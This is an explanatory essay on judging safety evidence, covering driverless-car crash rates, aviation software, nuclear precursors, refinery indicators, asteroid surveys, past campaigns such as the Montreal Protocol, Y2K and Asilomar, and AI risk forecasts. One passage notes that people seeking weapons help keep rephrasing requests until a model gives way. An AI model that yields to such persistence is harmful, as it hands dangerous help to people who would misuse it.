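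Stronger claims take much longer to establish. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it if it was real, would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Human driving also keeps changing, and the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that cars may improve faster once they are on the road, so waiting for proof could delay those improvements.

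Researchers got round the problem by counting injuries, which are more common. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would meet the corresponding standard. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven far enough for researchers to compare injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and matches the human figures to the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was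 significantly more common than for human drivers.

Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. Researchers read the company reports of each crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had such crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles and varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher.

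Insurance claims provide another check because they don't depend on anybody calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, bodily-injury claims were 92% lower for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers in general. They were still 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, a comparison that separates the driver's effect from the vehicle's a little better because newer cars have more safety equipment.

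Anybody who wants to make such comparisons has plenty of chances to go wrong:

- Companies had to report very small incidents, such as a scraped undercarriage, while IIHS says people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Only 22% of the 736 relevant reports described something a person would probably have taken to the police.
- National statistics often count crashes, while a fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles. Waymo gives American figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A researcher who mixed the two could make an average driver look almost twice as dangerous as average.
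- Driverless cars often travel empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, and an empty car has fewer people to hurt. People were injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars.
- Companies write the crash reports themselves. When Jang used a language model to code who had hit whom, it tended to adopt the company's version. Of 26 crashes in which the point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, the model identified seven.

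These problems probably affect the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether it has one. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS used different methods and an earlier period and found an 81% reduction.

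There is less evidence about deaths. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but that minimum applies only if nobody has died. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths and serious injuries in one category. It reports 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, about three instead of 58. This category is a much better surrogate for deaths than minor crashes are. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so they are evidence about all those versions together more than about the one now on the road.

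Other companies' records can't support any such conclusion, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS points out that nobody can work out how often the other companies' cars crash without knowing their mileage.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. The usual requirement for an airliner's most critical software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't show that software meets this requirement. By the same arithmetic as for cars, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 34 years, and any change to the software would mean starting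 again.

Engineers had hoped to get round this by combining several less reliable programs. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and each version fails in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption of independence in 1986 with 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because different programmers find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli's central point is that nobody can assume independence, and that measuring it precisely enough would take as long as the test it was meant to replace.

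Aviation regulators therefore judge how engineers specify, write and check the software. This measure is also indirect, and it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In each, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a control system to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

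### Reactors and the accidents that almost happened

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear engineers to calculate a rate by counting them, so they estimate it using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and trace what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They then multiply the probabilities along each path to a damaged core and add up the results. Pumps and valves fail often enough that engineers can use observed failure rates for many of the steps.

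The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) did this for American reactors and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in March 1979, within the first 500 or so reactor-years of American commercial operation. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident that early was about 2.5%. The accident is a good reason to suspect that the engineers left something out or set some probabilities too low, though one accident can't refute the estimate.

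A better warning had come 18 months earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators, misled by an instrument, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and somebody found the open valve in time. The same sequence began the accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on that accident, led by John Kemeny, found that engineers had recognised the danger after Davis-Besse but that nobody had clearly warned Three Mile Island's operators.

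Nuclear regulators call events like the one at Davis-Besse accident precursors, and the Commission has had a programme to analyse them since 1979. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into the risk model and calculate the probability that the rest of the sequence would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

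A hypothetical reactor fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years with no accident. It has 20 precursors that each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, and one that had a one in 50 chance. Together they add up to 0.04 expected accidents, or roughly one per 25,000 reactor-years. The accident-free record alone could only show that the risk was below about one per 333 reactor-years. Precursors provide far more information than the absence of accidents, as long as the model correctly estimates how likely each one was to lead to core damage.

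That condition is hard to check for paths that nobody has thought of or that engineers have wrongly treated as separate. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup power equipment, and three reactors melted down. Engineers who assume that each generator fails independently will calculate a tiny probability for such a loss.

### Safe workers in a dangerous refinery

Companies in the chemical and oil industries have long counted injuries. Injury counts are a lagging indicator, meaning they measure harm that has already happened. Most of these injuries come from falls, cuts and vehicles, while explosions come from other failures, such as a blocked valve or a misread gauge. A company can therefore get better at preventing falls while its tanks and pipes deteriorate.

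BP's refinery at Texas City had a low injury rate before March 2005, when workers overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) concluded that managers had relied on the injury rate as a sign of safety, although it did not accurately reflect the risk of an explosion. In most of the 17 startups over the previous five years, the liquid or pressure in the same tower had risen abnormally high, but nobody had investigated these events as near misses.

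Five years later, managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were aboard the *Deepwater Horizon* on the day it exploded, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work. The same day, the crew ran a pressure test to see whether the well was sealed, got a result indicating it was not, and explained the result away. The explosion killed eleven people. Transocean told its shareholders in 2011 that, by its usual statistics, the year of the explosion had been its best for safety, and it paid its executives safety bonuses accordingly.

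After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 that sorts indicators into four tiers. The top two count leaks of dangerous material, by size. The third counts occasions when a plant exceeded its safe limits or a safety device had to act, and the fourth covers routine matters such as overdue inspections. The lower tiers are leading indicators, which measure the conditions that come before harm. They provide many more events to count, but staff can improve the figures by reporting less, which isn't possible with explosions.

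### Counting asteroids before one arrives

No large asteroid has struck the Earth in recorded history, so astronomers measure success by the share of large near-Earth asteroids they have found. In 1998 NASA accepted the goal of finding 90% of those more than a kilometre across within ten years. To know the percentage, astronomers need to estimate how many they have missed, and one way is to check how often a new search turns up asteroids already in the catalogue. If a search picks out 100 asteroids more than a kilometre across without regard to the catalogue, and 93 are already in it, the catalogue is probably about 93% complete. Using a space telescope, Amy Mainzer and colleagues estimated in 2011 that there were about 981 near-Earth asteroids of this size, of which surveys had found 911.

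Finding asteroids lowers the estimated risk of an impact, even though it doesn't move them, because astronomers can calculate each known asteroid's orbit and rule out an impact for the next century or so. Most of the remaining risk comes from asteroids that nobody has found. This is one of the few cases in which a field can show progress against a catastrophe without any catastrophes to count.

The measure covers only asteroids above a chosen size. In February 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured around 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. It had come from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can't look. The 90% figure was still accurate, because the object was too small to count towards it. Congress had also set a goal of finding 90% of asteroids over 140 metres by 2020, and surveys had found fewer than half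 by then.

### What carries over to AI

| Field | What people count | What they compare it with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Deaths per boarding | Earlier decades, other countries | One crash can dominate five years; credit remains unclear |
| Drug trials | Deaths among treated patients | Patients on placebo | Suppressing extra heartbeats, a surrogate, raised deaths |
| Driverless cars | Crashes and injuries per million miles | Human drivers in the same places | Different reporting rules; empty cars; too little evidence on deaths |
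| Critical software | Failures in testing, then quality of design and checking | A required failure rate | Tests would take millennia; design assumptions can be wrong |
| Nuclear power | Calculated core-damage risk, precursors | Risk targets, earlier years | Missing or linked failure paths; warnings that nobody passes on |
| Oil and chemicals | Injuries, leaks, failed safety checks | Other plants, earlier years | Low injury rates before major explosions |
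| Asteroids | Share of large objects found | Estimated total | No protection from smaller objects |

Like the nuclear industry, AI has had few catastrophes to count. It also changes quickly, as driverless cars do, and the changes can be larger. When Waymo updates its software, the new version still drives the same kind of car on the same streets, so the old version's record is still some guide to how safe the new one is. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not do at all, and people may give it access to systems they kept from the earlier one.

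AI also lacks an agreed unit of exposure. Airlines have boardings and reactors have years of operation, but a count of AI conversations would weigh a request for a recipe the same as an agent working unsupervised for a day on a company's servers. The choice of unit can change the apparent trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows this with driverless cars, where incident counts rose slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. Researchers could calculate the rate because companies had reported their mileage in California, but they had to divide incidents from several places by miles from California alone.

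Another difficulty is that some people deliberately try to make AI models fail. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rephrasing the request until a model gives way, whereas a motorist doesn't search for the one stretch of road on which a car's brakes will fail. A failure rate of one in a million ordinary conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk from that person.

In one respect, AI is easier to study than a reactor or an airliner. Testers can run the same model thousands of times at low cost, under conditions too dangerous to try with real passengers, and compare it with an altered copy. Researchers can also give a randomly chosen group of people access to a model and see whether they get further with a dangerous task than people without it. Such experiments can provide the comparison group that the aviation team never had. But they still measure a surrogate, and as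 with the heart drugs, researchers have to find out whether improving the surrogate reduces the harm.

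## How were past campaigns against a technological danger judged?

Because a new technology has no long record of accidents, the closest precedents for the AI risk community are earlier campaigns in which people foresaw a danger and acted before most of the harm had happened. Five left enough evidence to judge: the campaigns to protect the ozone layer, repair the year 2000 computer bug, limit the number of nuclear-armed states, keep fission research from Nazi Germany, and make genetic engineering safe. Admirers have called all five successes, but the evidence is far better for some than for others.

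### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most spray cans and refrigerators, would drift to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

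Researchers have measured the steps linking the Montreal Protocol to reduced ozone loss. In 1987 NASA flew an aircraft from Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply just where chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone, rose. The amount of CFC-11 in the air, one of the main ozone-depleting gases, has fallen since the mid-1990s. In 2018 Susan Strahan and Anne Douglass of NASA reported from satellite data that chlorine over Antarctica was falling too, and that winter ozone loss had shrunk by about 20% between 2005 and 2016.

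These measurements show that the damage is easing, but not how bad it would have become. To estimate that, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated the gases and production grew by 3% a year. They used a computer model of the atmosphere in which sunlight, chemistry and winds affect one another. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, sunburning ultraviolet light in the northern summer had more than doubled.

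The model also showed ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere staying constant until about 2053 and then falling almost to zero within five years, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the earlier trend. Changes in circulation had cooled the air there enough to start the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

A counterfactual like this combines physics with a guess about what people would have done. Scientists can check the physics by running the same model with real emissions and comparing the result with measured ozone, but they can't check the guess that production would have kept growing by 3% a year. At that rate, production would have reached about 2.7 times its 1987 level by 2020 and ten times by 2065. It is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing while two-thirds of the ozone disappeared, especially since the United States had acted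 before there was a treaty. The 67% is therefore the effect of regulation compared with permanent inaction. Compared with a treaty ten years later, the effect of the 1987 treaty would be much smaller, but still substantial because the gases stay in the air for decades.

Results for shorter periods depend less on the guess. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would already have been about 40% larger by 2013, and that a hole would have formed over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. A 2021 study by Paul Young and colleagues needed more assumptions because it followed a longer chain of effects. It included the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants, which would then absorb less carbon dioxide, and estimated that this alone would have added 0.5 to 1°C of warming by 2100.

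Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, had been among the first to describe how chlorine could destroy ozone, in 1974, so the modellers may not have been impartial. But the journal published the referees' reports on *What would have happened to the ozone layer* along with the replies, so anybody can read the objections. Groups using other models have also found severe ozone losses. NASA Earth Observatory quotes Stolarski as admitting that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

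An episode of cheating tested whether anyone would notice if the Montreal Protocol stopped working. Countries had agreed to end production of CFC-11 by 2010 and were reporting almost none. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration of the gas in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China, where investigators from an environmental group had already found foam manufacturers using the gas. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

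The monitoring worked because it did not depend on the honesty of the people it monitored. But it was slow, with about five years between the start of the rise and the first report. Too few stations were in the right places to locate the rest of the emissions.

The treaty requires a scientific assessment at least every four years. In the 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme project that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the rules.

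### The year 2000 repairs

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many programs would treat the year as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, warned of this in a 1993 article titled *Doomsday 2000*, and over the next few years companies and governments checked and repaired their systems. The research firm Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. The date passed without a disaster, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were a success or a waste of money.

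The bug was certainly real. Engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of a program, watch it fail, repair it and run it again. Some systems failed early. In the mid-1990s the cash registers of a greengrocer in Warren, Michigan, kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Others failed on or around 1 January 2000 despite the repairs. About 10,000 card terminals in British shops stopped working in the last days of December 1999 because they checked dates a few days ahead. For several hours the Pentagon could not process pictures from some of its spy satellites. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave 154 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, and staff did not find the fault until May.

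These failures show that a missed fault could do real harm, but the failures stayed local. If the worst forecasts had been right, those who did little should have suffered a lot. Italy, Russia and South Korea are the usual examples of countries that started late or spent little, and many small firms and schools in richer countries did almost nothing. None of them had noticeably more trouble than those that spent heavily. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been better for most systems.

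Defenders of the repairs reply that the low spenders depended less on computers, and that late starters could copy what others had learned. They also point out that everybody used much the same commercial software, so a repair in one country protected customers in another. If so, comparing countries can understate what the repairs prevented. Suppose two countries would each have had 100 serious failures, 90 of them in software that both buy from the same suppliers. One country pays to find and repair everything, including the suppliers' software, and has no failures. The other only installs the suppliers' corrected versions, and has ten. The comparison suggests that the first country's repairs prevented ten failures, but they prevented 100 at home and 90 abroad.

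The reply doesn't cover programs that an organisation wrote for itself, such as an Italian ministry's pension software, which no supplier in California could have repaired. If such programs had been as fragile as the direst forecasts assumed, the low spenders should have had serious failures in January. The repairs probably prevented many faults, some of them dangerous, while a good part of the money probably went on faults that people could have repaired afterwards. A more precise judgement is hard because there is no counterpart to the ozone simulations. Much of the forecasting came from consultants and firms that sold the repairs.

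### States that never built a bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 2026 there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

The difference between the 20 nuclear-armed countries Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist today is a poor measure of what diplomats achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful". A forecast like his also depends heavily on how many countries are able to build a bomb, and many of those may never have wanted one.

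It is hard to judge how well sanctions have worked against the spread of nuclear weapons. Since the late 1970s, American law has threatened countries that pursue these weapons with the loss of aid and trade. The record looks poor because sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already under way. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that they mostly work by deterring countries from starting. Governments with a lot to lose from sanctions never begin, which leaves only those with little to lose, and sanctions fail against them.

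Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 14, and sanctions stop one of the six that go ahead. Someone who counts only those six will conclude that sanctions work one time in six, when the threat and the sanctions together stopped 15 of the 20. The better the threat works, the harder it will probably be to stop the governments that go ahead anyway.

Readers should be suspicious of hidden success like this, since the man with the elephant powder claimed it too, but Miller's claim can be tested. If he is right, countries that depend heavily on the United States should have become less likely to start a programme once the threat was credible, and the countries that started one anyway should have been isolated ones. He found both patterns in worldwide data from 1950 to 2000. He also studied the records of South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection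 and gave up their programmes under American pressure. Scholars who discussed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum on international security, mostly accepted his case, and Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on sanctions from the mid-1970s onwards convincing.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power stations were no more likely than others to seek a bomb, even though they generally have more of the knowledge and equipment to build one. He attributes this to monitoring, which can detect a weapons programme, and to these countries' greater exposure to sanctions.

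Doubts remain because several things changed at about the same time. During the 1970s most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common restrictions. Countries that depend on the United States are also often its allies, so they may have refrained from seeking weapons because they felt protected. But South Korea and Taiwan started programmes before the sanctions laws despite having American protection. Very few countries start a weapons programme in any decade, so a handful of cases can also change the statistics.

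The deterrent could also weaken without anyone noticing at first. Sanctions persuade a government to give way only if it expects them to be lifted once it has. Miller (2019) urged policymakers to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful. A contributor to the ISSF discussion took Donald Trump's reversal of the agreement with Iran as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to break their predecessors' promises.

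### Szilárd's secret

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb. He patented the idea in 1934 and, by 1936 according to the research group AI Impacts, had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret. Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, later studied his efforts because people cite him as someone who foresaw a technological danger years ahead and reduced it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her study, concludes that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military.

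Szilárd tried again after German chemists discovered uranium fission. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the campaign from letters, cables and interviews. In January 1939 Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, that scientists might soon need to stop publishing.

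By the middle of March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their results to a journal on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilárd and Edward Teller debated with Fermi whether to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait. Leading British physicists supported the delay, a group in Washington joined it, and Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Denmark to cooperate.

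The French group refused. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. They also feared losing credit, and with it funding for nuclear power. They published their estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look possible. According to MIRI's summary, this led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

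The campaign nevertheless had a lasting effect on physicists' behaviour. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that it created physicists' first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds, which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. More than a year after Szilárd began, physicists' self-censorship was fairly complete. Weart lists three discoveries of spring 1940 that they kept out of print: that graphite would work in a reactor, that reactors could make plutonium, and that people could realistically separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

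Whether Szilárd's secrecy slowed Germany depends largely on why German scientists did not use graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and concluded that it was unsuitable. *Piles of piles* (2020) takes the older view that his measurement ended German work on graphite as a moderator and left the programme dependent on heavy water from Norway, which Allied bombers and commandos kept disrupting. If that is right, publishing Fermi's result might have shown the Germans their mistake, and Szilárd's secrecy may have kept them from building a working reactor.

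Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the story of a simple mistake. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that Bothe's graphite had impurities equivalent to about 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons, while the purest American graphite had about 1.4. Bothe had thought his graphite was probably the purest that anyone made in large quantities. The American graphite was purer mainly because it was made from an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. German firms had lost their imports of American coke in January 1940 and needed what they had for steel. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron problem but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

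Park and colleagues' main argument considerably weakens the case for Szilárd, although it is not about him. The Germans could have learned from Fermi's figure a year earlier that pure carbon would work, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it.

Whether Szilárd was right to try is a separate question. In 1939 it was reasonable to fear a German bomb, and the Allies had no good way to check whether Germany was building one. According to a reviewer in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, the Americans could be confident that it was not only after they had invaded and reached Germany's scientists and laboratories. MIRI's summary therefore concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things might have gone, though they may have made little actual difference because Germany was far behind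 for unrelated reasons.

Secrecy also had a drawback. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, inferred that somebody was building a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme.

Historians also give less weight to Szilárd's most famous achievement, the 1939 letter about nuclear weapons that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, than popular accounts do, which treat it as the start of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein told Grace that the letter led to a modest committee, which financed experiments and by about 1941 thought a bomb would probably be too difficult to build during the war. The push to build one came from a British report that year, which persuaded the science administrator Vannevar Bush. Wellerstein doubts that the timing of the bomb would have changed much without the letter.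 This reduces both Szilárd's credit for alerting the Allies and his blame for the arms race that followed.

### Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. He planned to put the combined DNA back into *E. coli* but decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. The following year Herbert Boyer described a far easier way of joining DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. They acknowledged in the letter that nobody had yet established a hazard, but wrote that "prudence suggests that the potential hazard be seriously considered" (reproduced in a keynote talk, US National Institutes of Health [NIH], 2022).

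In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of the experiments. The following February about 150 scientists and physicians met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and, as the Center for Genetics and Society recounts, graded experiments by risk and kept the most dangerous off limits. The rest could resume under safety rules, which NIH then made a condition of its funding.

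The campaign was remarkably successful in getting people to comply. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that scientists everywhere respected the halt in research, even though many disagreed with it and nobody could enforce it. Companies also followed the later rules, although NIH had no power over them. But the research turned out to be fairly safe, so the precautions almost certainly did not prevent a disaster.

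Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known this in 1975. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the call for a halt but soon changed his mind. Even a small chance of a terrible disaster can justify a pause of a few months, so the people who urged caution did not have to think one likely. Grace tentatively sides with the scientists who thought the concern worth acting on, given what they knew then.

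She also considers whether the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and the new rules halve the chance. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the rules prevent half the illness. If it would destroy civilisation, the rules only increase the average time until that happens from one month to two. The scientists also relied partly on a weakened strain of *E. coli* that they believed could not survive outside the laboratory, but it later proved hardier than they had thought. Grace suggests studying how often harmless organisms escaped after Asilomar to find out how well the containment worked. This count would be a useful surrogate measure even though the feared organism never existed.

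It is less clear that the same people would have stopped the research altogether if it had looked really dangerous. Berg, Watson and others observed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Many at the meeting wanted above all to avoid government regulation. On the last night, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be liable if the research hurt anyone. His talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on rules the next day.

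The best evidence that Asilomar did any good is that it made laboratories safer, which was not its stated purpose. Many scientists were entering the subject from other fields with little idea of how to handle microbes, and the new rules forced them to learn. MIRI lists better laboratory safety among Grace's main conclusions, and adds that the conference plausibly averted regulation, which may or may not have been a good thing. But David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thinks that worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural ones, which are still likely to be more effective. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* criticises the mindset that came out of the meeting for equating safety with physical containment, which makes little sense for crops and other organisms that people intend to release.

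Even if the danger had been real, it would be hard to show that the precautions prevented harm. Every laboratory observed the halt, so there was no group that continued the experiments to compare against.

### What made a claim credible

Claims of success were easier to believe when the evidence had some of four marks:

- **A measured mechanism.** Somebody has observed the steps by which the action was supposed to reduce the harm, as researchers did with chlorine and ozone.
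- **A comparison group.** Similar people, countries or systems went without the action, and somebody checked how they fared.
- **An independent model.** People with no stake in the campaign have estimated what would have happened without it, using assumptions that others can change.
- **Dated records of decisions.** Documents from the time show what people knew and planned before anybody could know the outcome.

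| Campaign | Measured mechanism | Comparison group | Independent model | Dated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, in the air itself | None for the whole planet | Largely: several groups, public review | Yes: treaty, production reports |
| Year 2000 repairs | Yes, for single programs | Low spenders, but they shared repaired software | No | Many, mostly inside companies |
| Nuclear sanctions | Partly, in a few countries | Countries with less to lose, and earlier years | Partly: academic statistics | Yes, for some countries |
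| Szilárd's secrecy | Weak: the Germans found the boron themselves | None | No | Yes: letters and cables |
| Asilomar | Only for general laboratory safety | None | No | Yes: letters, votes, guidelines |

Campaigns needed more than good records to make a strong claim of success. Szilárd and the Asilomar scientists left some of the best records, and historians can say almost to the day who persuaded whom. These records show that behaviour changed, and often why, but they can't show that the scientists' worry was justified. Records are more useful for disproving a claim. Wellerstein could reject the legend of the Einstein letter because the later history of the American programme shows who decided to build a bomb, and when.

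The ozone campaign has the strongest claim to success, although nobody could compare the Earth with an unregulated one. Scientists understood the chemistry well enough to model what would have happened without regulation, and other scientists could rerun the model with different assumptions. The year 2000 repairs had a comparison group, and engineers could demonstrate the fault on any desktop computer, yet the size of the repairs' effect is still disputed. Shared software made the comparison unreliable, and testing one program did not show what thousands of simultaneous failures would do to a bank or a power grid.

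Independence matters most when the evidence includes a forecast of harm, because the size of the apparent success depends on the forecast. Someone who predicts 1,000 deaths and sees ten can claim to have saved 990 lives. Had they predicted 10,000, they could claim 9,990. The result of the ozone simulations depends in the same way on Newman's 3% growth rate, which is open to challenge but at least visible to readers.

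These five campaigns can't show how often early action works, because people remember them for their fame or drama and have forgotten most warnings that led nowhere. Even a single well-documented case is limited evidence. Ord (2022) draws lessons from the development of the atomic bomb but warns that it depended partly on chance and might have gone differently a second time. He compares its history to another traveller's account of a journey through a nearby country, useful for spotting dangers but not as a map.

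## Does being right about AI count as success?

When people ask the AI risk community for its track record, members often cite their forecasts. Some predicted years ahead that AI would improve fast and misbehave in particular ways, and a good deal of that has come true. But a track record can also mean a record of reducing harm, and the community could forecast accurately without reducing harm, just as a meteorologist may predict every storm correctly without reducing the damage.

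### What Dylan Matthews took back

Dylan Matthews reported on an effective altruism conference in 2015, where most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He worried in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for the world's poorest people. In his 2026 essay he says it is now extremely obvious that he was wrong.

Matthews says his mistake was dismissing an idea these people were all open to, that AI could be hugely important, would probably improve quickly and might well upend society. He does not say that he should have adopted their views of how dangerous AI was, and he points out that they disagreed with one another then and still do. He had dismissed the idea because he assumed that if it were true, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing, and because he distrusted any argument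 that needed many leaps of imagination.

He now trusts the community's forecasts much more, including short-range ones. He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 he calls very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year.

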